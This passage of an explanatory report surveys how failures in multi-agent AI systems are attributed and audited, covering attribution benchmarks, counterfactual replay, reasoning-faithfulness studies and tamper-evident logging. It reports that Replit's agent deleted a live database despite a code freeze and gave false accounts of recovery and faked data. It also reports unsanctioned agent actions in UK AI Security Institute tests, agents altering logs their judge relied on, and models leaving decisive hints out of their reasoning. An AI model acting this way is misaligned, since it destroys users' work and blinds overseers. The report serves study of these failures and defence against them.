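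*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network for the task. It converts each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the network scores every step as a possible cause of the failure. After training on about 4,200 artificial failures, the network found 29.6% of the decisive steps in the short Who&When logs and 23.0% in the long ones. It is designed to give early steps more weight, which added about three percentage points here. That suits a dataset labelled by the earliest error, but it could reduce accuracy where the label goes to the last agent that could have prevented the failure.

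*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) combines each step with its neighbours and the record of the agent that took it. ASCon did very well on TracerTraj, the dataset it was trained for, but far less well on Who&When without further training. It was more useful as an aid to a large model. Adding its predictions to the input of DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

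CoLFA, the method in Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), needs no training. It starts from the team's final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and distinctive details, such as numbers, that recur in different steps. A large model then reads the steps selected this way in detail, with a brief overview of the rest. Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods under the same conditions, and CoLFA had the highest step accuracy with both of their main models. With GLM-5.3-Flash on Who&When, it beat the next best method by four logs out of 184.

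| Dataset | Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 55% | 10% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 35% | 20% |
| Who&When | StepFinder | Not reported | 28% |
| Who&When | ASCon alone | 46% | 20% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon | 67% | 43% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66% | 47% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52% | 24% |
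| TraceElephant | Search agent with full logs | 66% | 30% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81% | 63% |

Only the Who&When rows can be compared, and only roughly. For example, GPT-4o and CoLFA had the correct answers to the teams' questions, but StepFinder did not use them. TraceElephant uses a different rule for choosing the decisive step. LongRCA's logs average 156 steps, and Luo and colleagues withheld the correct answers for that dataset. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which introduced the dataset, also separates collections of natural failures from collections of failures that researchers caused by inserting errors.

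Inserted errors give firmer labels because the researchers know what they changed. According to *ReCast* (2026), the successor dataset Who&When Pro has 12,326 failures, each made by adding one error to a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. But the insertion can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning on its own, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. It still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in the two systems that record reasoning.

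In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on its labels scored almost 100%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. In AFTraj, a dataset with both inserted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real failures.

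### Earliest error, necessary condition, last chance

Better methods can't settle which step deserves the label. Who&When chooses the earliest decisive error, which is the planner's error in the laboratory case. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, they treat the run as recoverable until that agent misses it, so their rule picks the checker's step. Their formal definition requires every feasible continuation to fail, but an agent might always recover by luck, so people applying the rule have to rely on what each agent was supposed to do.

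*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. By this test, the buyer's order is also responsible, because the buyer could have asked for approval despite the planner's advice. The violation couldn't have happened without the order, but the buyer acted sensibly on what it had been told. The test is better at finding places where a repair would work than at finding mistakes. A developer may care most about where a repair would work, and might repair the checker first because a working checker would also catch errors that the planner hasn't made yet.

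Sometimes no agent is at fault for a failed run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that must always name an agent would have wrongly blamed one in each of those runs.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

All these definitions depend on what would have happened if something had been different, but a log records only what did happen. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a reader of a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They cite an earlier study in which poor checking was also frequent in successful runs. Similarly, the laboratory's checker may skip the policy every day without consequence.

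People usually label logs by imagining how the run would have gone if a step had been different. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, applied the same kind of definition as Who&When without rerunning anything. In a replay, the developer tests the alternative by restoring the run to the suspected step, changing that step and letting the agents continue.

Ma and colleagues' system does this automatically. It proposes an explanation for the failure, edits an instruction or plan at the suspected point, and reruns the team from there. With Magentic-One, it turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its explanations. It could not settle the rest, for instance because an agent may not carry out the edited instruction. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair does not show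 that the edited step was the only cause.

Replay helped Chen and colleagues' search agent find the right step in only six more of the 220 logs. But the score measures agreement with human labels, and when the replay and a label disagree about what would have happened, the replay may be right. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring diagnoses through replay in a deterministic environment, with no model judge. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested CoLFA's answers by correcting the steps it names and rerunning the teams.

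A single replay is unreliable because a run may succeed the second time by chance, even if the correction did nothing. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reruns a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. If the laboratory's team obeys the rule in 20 of 50 unchanged replays and in 45 of 50 with the planner corrected, the correction raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. Running only one replay of each kind would often give a misleading result.

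The replay must also start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model and saving the environment at 24 points. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. Saving that position too removed every difference.

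A developer who compared the copies only with one another would have thought the replay was exact. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, but nobody has measured how much they would affect a model's behaviour. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, because the same request can produce different outputs. Developers can still compare many changed and unchanged replays if the unchanged ones resemble the original run closely enough.

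### From a component to a person

Replay can show that correcting the planner would probably have prevented the purchase, but not that the planner's developer is to blame. Chen and colleagues assign failures to a "functional component", which can't be held accountable and may be a planning module inside a single agent.

The component at fault may be a file rather than an agent. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which an instruction file sends invoices under $50,000 to the ordinary payments department. The current policy sets the limit at $25,000, so an invoice for $45,000 skips the procurement review. If the laboratory's planner had likewise copied €1,000 from an outdated file, replaying the run with a corrected file would identify the file as a cause. Someone would still have to find out whose job it was to update the file, whether the manager announced the new limit, and whether the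 developer knew that the checker often cleared orders without opening the policy.

Moral responsibility depends on whether these people could have foreseen the outcome, which Hu and colleagues also require, and on what they could have done. The staff member who asked for the pumps helped cause the purchase but probably did nothing wrong. A manager who had heard that the checker was unreliable and kept using it may deserve more blame than whoever forgot to update the file, even if replay shows that either could have prevented the purchase.

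Legal responsibility depends on duties set by law and contract, and it can fall on someone who made no mistake. The university may have to pay the supplier for the pumps no matter which agent failed. To connect the planner's error to a person, an investigator also needs records of who configured the team of agents and who authorised it to buy. Who&When's labels do not include this information.

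## Replit's deleted database: an agent's account against the record

The agent failures in Who&When caused no losses, but in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. When the customer questioned it, the agent wrote a detailed confession that was partly true and partly false. Nobody can check the confession's best-known claim, that the agent had "panicked".

The agent belonged to Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. This is known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the program.

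### Nine days of vibe coding

Lemkin posted publicly about the project as it went along. The timeline below relies mainly on The Register's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), and on TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Their dates sometimes differ by a day.

| July 2025 | Event |
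|---|---|
| 12 | Lemkin writes that he built a prototype in a few hours |
| 17 or 18 | He complains that the agent has been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports |
| 18 | He posts that the agent has deleted the production database, the one holding live data |
| 18 or 19 | He posts that he can restore the data after all, although the agent had told him this was impossible |
| 19 | He goes back to using Replit |
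| 20 | He reports that the agent has broken another freeze within seconds; Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responds publicly |

The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent first reported that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" since Lemkin's last login to clear the data. It admitted to deleting the entire database without permission only when Lemkin asked, and then told him that the deletion was irreversible.

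Other evidence supports only some of what the agent wrote.

| The agent's claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Masad confirmed this |
| It did so during a freeze and without permission | Lemkin's posts describe the freeze and his instructions |
| Nobody could restore the data | Replit's rollback function restored it |
| It destroyed months of work | Lemkin had been building the app for nine days, though the contact data may have been older |
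| Lemkin had "protection in place" against this | The freeze was a written instruction, which the platform had no means of enforcing |
| It acted because it panicked | None |

The agent's account of how it deleted the data is also hard to follow. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent named the command, "npm run db:push". This normally runs the tool Drizzle, which changes the layout of a database's tables to match the program's code. The agent wrote that it panicked because the database already appeared empty, and that it thought the command was safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected".

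If the database was already empty, this command did not empty it. The agent claimed in another message that Drizzle had replaced the tables with empty ones, but Drizzle should not have done that if it found nothing to change. An earlier command may have done the damage, or the agent may have mixed up several commands. The agent could therefore have deleted the data, as it confessed, but in a different way than it described.

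Some of the agent's claims spread anyway. 80 Level reported that Lemkin had spent months on the database. AI-generated text in the OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss".

People's accounts differ too. SaaStr describes eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze, while The Register links the warnings to a database of 4,000 people the agent had made up. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces the opening of a Fast Company interview with Masad, credits Replit with the recovery.

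### Three kinds of evidence

The public evidence about the agent's motives comes from explanations it wrote after the deletion. A model writes such explanations from the text in its input, so if the earlier commands and results are still there, it can report them much as a person reading the log could. It probably has little other information about why it ran a command. The agent's statement "I panicked" is how a person might explain the same mistake.

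The questions also influence the answers. When Lemkin asked the agent about deleting the database without permission, his question already stated what it would confess to. He later asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin also had it write an apology to Replit's support staff, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. In *AuditBench*, models that researchers steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. An investigator can still use a later explanation as a lead. In this case the agent named a command and an instruction file, and an investigator can look for both.

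Reasoning that the agent wrote before the command would be better evidence than its later messages, because neither the deletion nor Lemkin's questions could have influenced it. If the agent had written that the freeze did not cover database commands, that would show the instruction was still in its input and had not dropped out during a long session. Replit would then have a different problem to fix. The messages that the press quoted about the deletion all came afterwards, so they cannot settle whether the instruction had dropped out. Even a complete log would leave open whether the reason the agent wrote down was what led it to act.

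Records kept by other systems are the best evidence of what happened. A database log can show when the rows disappeared and which command removed them, and the platform's access records can show whose credentials the command used. If nobody had altered them, these records together could resolve the contradiction about Drizzle, but they could not show why the agent chose the command. A tamper-evident log would help establish whether anyone had altered the records.

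Replit's platform also saves checkpoints, which are copies of a project at particular moments. According to Replit's current documentation, a checkpoint preserves the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the database, among other things. If one checkpoint contains the contacts and the next does not, the deletion happened between them, but an investigator would still need the command history to find the cause. The successful rollback was enough to show that the agent's claim to have destroyed every version was false.

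Lemkin called that claim a lie. To prove this, he would need evidence that the agent had the correct information and wrote something else. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would make the claim a confident guess. The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's statement. The fake data and reports are a separate complaint, which missing documentation about rollbacks would not explain.

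### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Researchers test written reasoning by giving a model a reason for its answer that they control. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

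acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If 60 answers switch and 15 of them mention the hint, the rate is 25%. If 6 of the 60 would have switched anyway by chance, and none of those 6 mentioned the hint, the rate among the remaining 54 is about 28%.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a study of this kind on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often followed a hint without mentioning it, though later papers give different figures. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports acknowledgement rates as low as 25%, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts them below 20%. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study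 used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

Even when the rates are low, the rest of the reasoning may be true. A model can work through a question correctly but leave out the remark that decided its answer, and that remark may be the most important fact for an investigator. If the laboratory's purchasing agent had split the order because an email from the supplier suggested it, reasoning that discussed only the broken freezer would mislead the investigator.

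*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 paper, examines whether open models acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer users see. It counts words related to the hint in both the reasoning and the answer. A user in Lemkin's position, who relies on the agent's chat messages, would miss an acknowledgement that appeared only in the reasoning. Counting words is a rough method, because a model that mentions a hint to reject it uses the same words as one that follows it.

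*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard that does not depend on hints. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning, with no shortcut around it. This gives three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

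To test for a shortcut, the researchers block parts of the text and compare the model's answers when it can use everything, when information from the prompt can reach the answer only through the reasoning, and when it can use only the prompt. If the prompt-only answers match the normal ones, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. The test requires access to the model's internal workings, which a customer like Lemkin does not have.

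One could reply to these results that written reasoning is often informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A model comparing ten suppliers' prices, discounts and delivery times may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. Changing one of those results should then change the final choice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this kind of test, inserting errors into a model's reasoning and measuring their effect on what follows. It finds that the causal role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is, and that models sometimes bypass what they have written.

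The reply is a good reason to keep and read reasoning logs, particularly for long plans. An agent that needs twenty steps to sabotage something would probably find it hard to keep all of them out of its reasoning. But an agent can run a single database command without writing out any reasoning, so the reply hardly applies to the Replit incident. Even on a hard task, the reasoning an agent needs to write down can be incomplete. In the supplier comparison, the model could depend on every number it wrote down and still omit the instruction that made it favour one supplier.

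Most of these experiments use questions with short answers, so their rates should not be applied directly to coding agents. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, described earlier, are closer to agents' ordinary work, and the written reasoning often did not mention cheating there either.

### Who accepted responsibility

Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened. He could accept fault before the investigation was finished, without knowing why the agent ran the command, because the platform had let an agent doing development work reach live data.

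SaaStr may also have been partly at fault, since by its own account Lemkin's team had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. But it is hard to blame them much, because Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" to people who cannot program.

Replit's main change was to give each app separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this as a beta release. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to internal documentation, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Real Python lists such a mode among the agent's current features.

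According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, still reach production when the user publishes the app. So a user who publishes without checking could lose data. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

Lemkin and Replit settled the matter more through their commercial relationship than through any log. Lemkin had his data back, an apology and the promise of a refund, and he was already using the product again. Replit had reason to keep a customer who expected to spend about $8,000 a month and was describing his experience in public. Nobody had to prove what caused the deletion or ask a court to decide who was liable. If the data had been lost for good, the two sides might have argued over whether Replit's design or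 Lemkin's decision to keep live data in an unfinished app was mainly to blame, and the missing records would have mattered much more.

Similar incidents have ended with different people taking the blame. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Code erased the live systems of a website run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. A set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the deletion, and Grigorev blamed his own over-reliance on the agent. Amazon blamed "user error" for an outage that followed changes by its coding agent. In the Replit and Amazon cases, the company that built the agent also held most of the evidence.

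People can also be wrong about whether data can be recovered. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting provider, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data. Railway later recovered it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days, during which PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup.

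The UK AI Security Institute published a much fuller investigation of its agents' unsanctioned actions, which came to light in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No comparable count exists for Replit's agent. The institute was more cautious about causes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its 35-page technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including the institute's own decisions to disable some safeguards and provide internet access, and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

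## Auditable Agents: what a log must contain to assign responsibility

A fuller log might have settled how Replit's agent deleted the database. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) make the broader claim in *AgentTrace* that recording an agent's reasoning, operations and surroundings in a fixed format enables "reliable failure attribution" and makes agents more accountable.

### What AgentTrace records

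AgentTrace is a Python package that developers can add to an existing agent without rewriting it. It produces three kinds of log entry:

- Operational entries cover each call to one of the agent's functions, with its start, end, duration, any error, and a summary of the inputs and result.
- Cognitive entries hold the prompts, the model's replies, and any plan or reasoning that the replies mark off as such.
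- Contextual entries cover contact with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

Every entry has the same header, which includes the time, the agent's name, a trace ID and a span ID. All the entries from one run share a trace ID, and a span ID marks a single operation within that run. Someone investigating the pump purchase could use the trace ID to collect the approval request, the line about staying under the limit and the two requests to the supplier, and put them in order.

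AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design and its implementation but report no experiments. They call the overhead minimal without measuring it, and they don't test whether AgentTrace helps anyone find the cause of a failure more often.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) provide some evidence for fixed fields. They planted failures in artificial logs and then searched for them. A text search for the entry showing which safety check had assessed a destructive action returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. The text search was crude, so a good commercial logging product might have done better.

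Fixed fields therefore make it easier to find an event when the investigator knows what to look for. Finding the cause of a failure is harder, as the tests on Who&When and TraceElephant showed. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the agent.

AgentTrace's format also has gaps that matter for accountability. It has no dedicated field for an approval or for the person the agent is acting for. It saves summaries of inputs and results, which may omit the detail in dispute.

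### Five conditions and a leaked email

Nian and colleagues work out what a log must contain from what an auditor has to establish. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The auditor has to establish five things, each of which needs its own condition: what the agent did, in what context, whether this broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is intact.

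Action recoverability means that the log has enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did. If the log records that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the results, the auditor can't tell whose data the agent read. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details recorded for each one, because a log can include every relevant action and still omit almost all the details.

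Lifecycle coverage means that the log records every phase of the run, including failed attempts and approvals. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, and the employee approved a reworded version. If the log contained only the database query and the final email, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had sent an ordinary message or reworded a blocked one to get past the check. Unless the system marks the start and end of each phase, an unrecorded phase looks the same as one that never happened.

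Policy checkability means that an auditor can tell from the log whether the agent followed a stated rule, such as one requiring approval before any email containing customer data leaves the company.

Responsibility attribution means the log connects the action to everyone and everything that passed the task along. Another agent may have asked the email agent to write to the customer, and an add-on from an outside supplier may have fetched the records. A log that named only the email agent would leave out both.

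Evidence integrity means that the auditor can detect later changes to the log. Without it, the company could delete the blocked first attempt from the log undetected.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches a minimum score for each of the five conditions, but they don't say where to set the minimums. A log can also score well on average while missing the entry that matters. If it records 99 of an agent's 100 actions but not the email, its coverage is high, but it is of little use for this complaint.

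### How one missing field can block a verdict

An auditor who applies a rule to a log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log does not allow a decision. Nian and colleagues prove a simple result about the third outcome. A rule is decidable only if:

fields the rule requires ⊆ fields found in the relevant log entries

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also appear on the right, so a log fails this condition if one required field is missing from all the relevant entries, no matter how many entries there are.

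Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for any email that sends customer data to an outside address. The auditor needs to know each email's recipient, whether a manager approved it, and whether it contained customer data. The log covers 10,000 emails but has no field for customer data. The 9,000 emails that stayed inside the company and the 800 that went outside with approval followed the rule whatever they contained. The auditor can't tell whether the other 200, which went outside without approval, broke it. Logging another 10,000 emails in the same way would add about 200 more undecidable cases.

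Nian and colleagues state the result for the whole rule, but in the example the missing field matters only for some emails. Those are the emails that might break the rule, so they are likely to be the ones in dispute.

A missing field can sometimes be reconstructed. If the log kept the text of the 200 emails, a person or a judge model could read them and identify those that contained customer data. The verdict would depend on that reader's accuracy, and the company would have to store the text of its emails.

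The framework covers only rules that a program can check. It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what would identify a person. The recipient's complaint may have more to do with that rule than with the rule on approvals.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the one before it:

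h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the log entry, h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

The table shows a chain of three log entries from the pump purchase. The last column shows the hashes that would result if somebody later changed the first entry to "manager approved". The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

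| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval requested for €780; manager away | 4f1a | 71d3 |
| 2 | One pump ordered, €390 | 9c07 | b65e |
| 3 | One pump ordered, €390 | e2b8 | 05ca |

To check the log, an auditor recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one. If somebody has changed the first entry and nothing else, the auditor gets 71d3 where the log has 4f1a.

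But someone with full control of the log can also replace the stored hashes with those in the last column, and the altered log will then pass. The auditor can detect this only if they know the original final hash, e2b8, from another source. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two entries remain a valid chain.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The company signs the log with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't sign an altered log, but the company can. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs as the strongest of four levels, above hash-chained logs, logs that permit only additions, and unprotected logs. That rank is too high in a dispute with the company itself, unless an outsider has kept an earlier signed hash of the log.

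### Anchoring the log outside the company

Agent Flight Recorder sends hashes outside the company at regular intervals. Its entries have eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of its software, and who delegated the task. Unlike AgentTrace, it deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the form of this reasoning varies between models and versions, that it may contain private or proprietary material, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it.

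The recorder groups entries into batches, of 100 in most of the tests. It hashes the entries in each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The recorder combines the root with the hash from the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. To prove later that an entry belonged to a batch of 100, the company has to disclose only that entry's record and about seven hashes.

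Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the final entry. Adding the batches revealed the changes at all ten. They also created two conflicting versions of the same log, each consistent in itself, and only the published codes exposed the false one.

Entries remain vulnerable until the recorder publishes their batch. With 100 entries to a batch and one entry a second, an entry can wait up to 100 seconds. Smaller batches shorten the wait but raise the total cost of publishing. At the prices the study assumes, publishing the codes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

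A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. If the laboratory and its supplier both accept an auditor or a timestamping service, they could send it their latest hashes instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this may be cheaper and simpler, but did not test it against their own system.

### False, missing and misleading entries

All these techniques protect an entry only once it has been written. If the purchasing agent falsely records that the manager approved the order, and no other system checks, the hash chain preserves the false statement. The agent may also be able to access the log itself. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, found that agents could alter the logs their judge relied on, and added an outside log that the agents could neither read nor write.

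A hash chain also can't show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Entries can also disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives permission to refund $450 and issues the refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still valid, and nothing in it shows that the record of the refund is missing.

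Shaw tested this on a system that decides whether each of an agent's actions may go ahead. The test program kept its own list of the decisions it received and compared them with the chain after each failure. In one set-up, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs lost a total of seven decisions, but every chain still passed verification. In the other set-up, the system saved each entry before giving its answer. Shaw found no missing decisions across 155,946 requests in 70 runs, most of which included a deliberate fault such as a crash or a full disk.

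The opposite error remained possible, since the log could show permission for an action the agent never took. In those 70 runs, 287 requests received no answer although the system had recorded a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after an agent would have stopped waiting. An agent that refuses to act without an answer would not have carried out these actions. An auditor who counted permissions as refunds would get the wrong total and need the payment system's records to correct it.

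Saving every decision first also slows the system down. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's agents could get a median of about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. The designer must also choose what happens when the log is unavailable. Shaw's system can either block the action or let it run and leave a marker for the missing decision. AgentTrace never lets a logging failure block an action. If a freezer is failing, the laboratory might reasonably prefer an unrecorded order to no order, but a bank would probably want to block an unrecorded transfer.

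Even the strictest of these designs covers only actions that pass through it. According to a proposed internet standard that Shaw quotes, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. Auditors need a second source, such as the supplier's invoices or the bank's statements.

### The evidence for Auditable Agents

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the team helped develop. They list this as a limitation.

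The strongest results concern the delay that checking and logging add to an agent's actions. A tool called Aegis intercepts each action before it runs, checks it against the rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and delayed 1% of the actions by more than 23 milliseconds. It would add less than two seconds in total to a run of 200 actions, and a single reply from the agent's model can take longer than that. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless actions.

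Bindschaedler and colleagues, who work independently of this team, also found that logging takes little time. Their full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to write an entry, compared with 20 for plain logging. Aegis's figure is much higher because it includes sending the action to a separate service and checking it against the rules. Unlike Shaw's test, neither of these waited for the database to safely store each entry, so the low figures may not apply to a log that must survive a crash.

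The second set of results is weaker. A scanner found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such problems are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs, but the scan did not examine the logs. The count may also include many false positives. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, the scanner classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

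The third set concerns logs that have lost the agents' names, for example because someone copied the text into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly changes how often it chooses certain words. A reader wouldn't notice the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can test which agent's pattern fits each passage. In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

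Nian, Cao and colleagues then tested whether a model could name the agent responsible for a failure in Who&When logs.

| Condition of the log | Responsible agent named correctly |
|---|---|
| Names intact | 35–54% |
| Names removed | 0–4% |
| Names removed, then restored with the keys | 21.5–24.5% |

The scores with names intact are well above 0–4%, but an auditor who knew which agents had taken part could have done at least as well by guessing. These scores are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published for the short Who&When logs, on which choosing one of the agents at random would be right 29% of the time.

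The method is more useful for showing who wrote what than for finding who caused a failure. It works only if the agents' operators set it up in advance, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the pattern.

"Auditable Agents" doesn't report a complete audit of any one system, from a real violation to a verdict. It gives good evidence that signed logs add little overhead, but it doesn't show that auditors who use them reach correct conclusions.

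### Following a task from one system to another

Responsibility is the condition that Aegis meets least well. It records which program carried out an action, but not the full delegation chain, which includes every person and program that passed the task along. Suppose a staff member asks the laboratory's planner agent for pumps, the planner instructs the buyer agent, and the buyer uses an ordering tool. If the log identifies the tool, the buyer and the planner for all ten orders placed that week, it has recovered three of the four links each time but no complete chain, because it never identifies the staff member, who is the only person involved.

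Agent Flight Recorder has a field for this. The buyer's entry would include the planner's identity, the authority the planner passed on, and the hash of the planner's entry for the request. If the planner's operator later edited that entry, its hash would no longer match the one in the buyer's log. For requests between organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token that states what the receiving agent may do. If the laboratory's token permitted purchases up to €500, the supplier could see that an order for €780 needed further approval.

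Such a chain works only if every system in it records it in a compatible form. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that saves developers from building a separate connection for each tool. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe welcomes a recent change that lets a company centrally control which agents may use which systems, but argues that the protocol still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

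That criticism is right about what a log should contain, but tracing has improved. The July 2026 version of the protocol standardizes the names under which systems pass trace IDs to one another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the laboratory's agent and the supplier's server both use these names, an investigator can match an order in one log with the same order in the other. The underlying proposal, *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025), covers only the names and formats of these identifiers. It doesn't specify which events to log, how to record an approval or how to protect the log from changes.

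The same version begins to retire MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months, according to Model Context Protocol. Developers are meant to use general-purpose tools instead, such as OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for collecting traces. These may well be better software, but each company still has to decide what to record.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with required fields for the agent's identity, its action, the outcome and the level of trust. Entries form a hash chain, and signatures are optional. Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which has not adopted it.

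### What fuller logs cost

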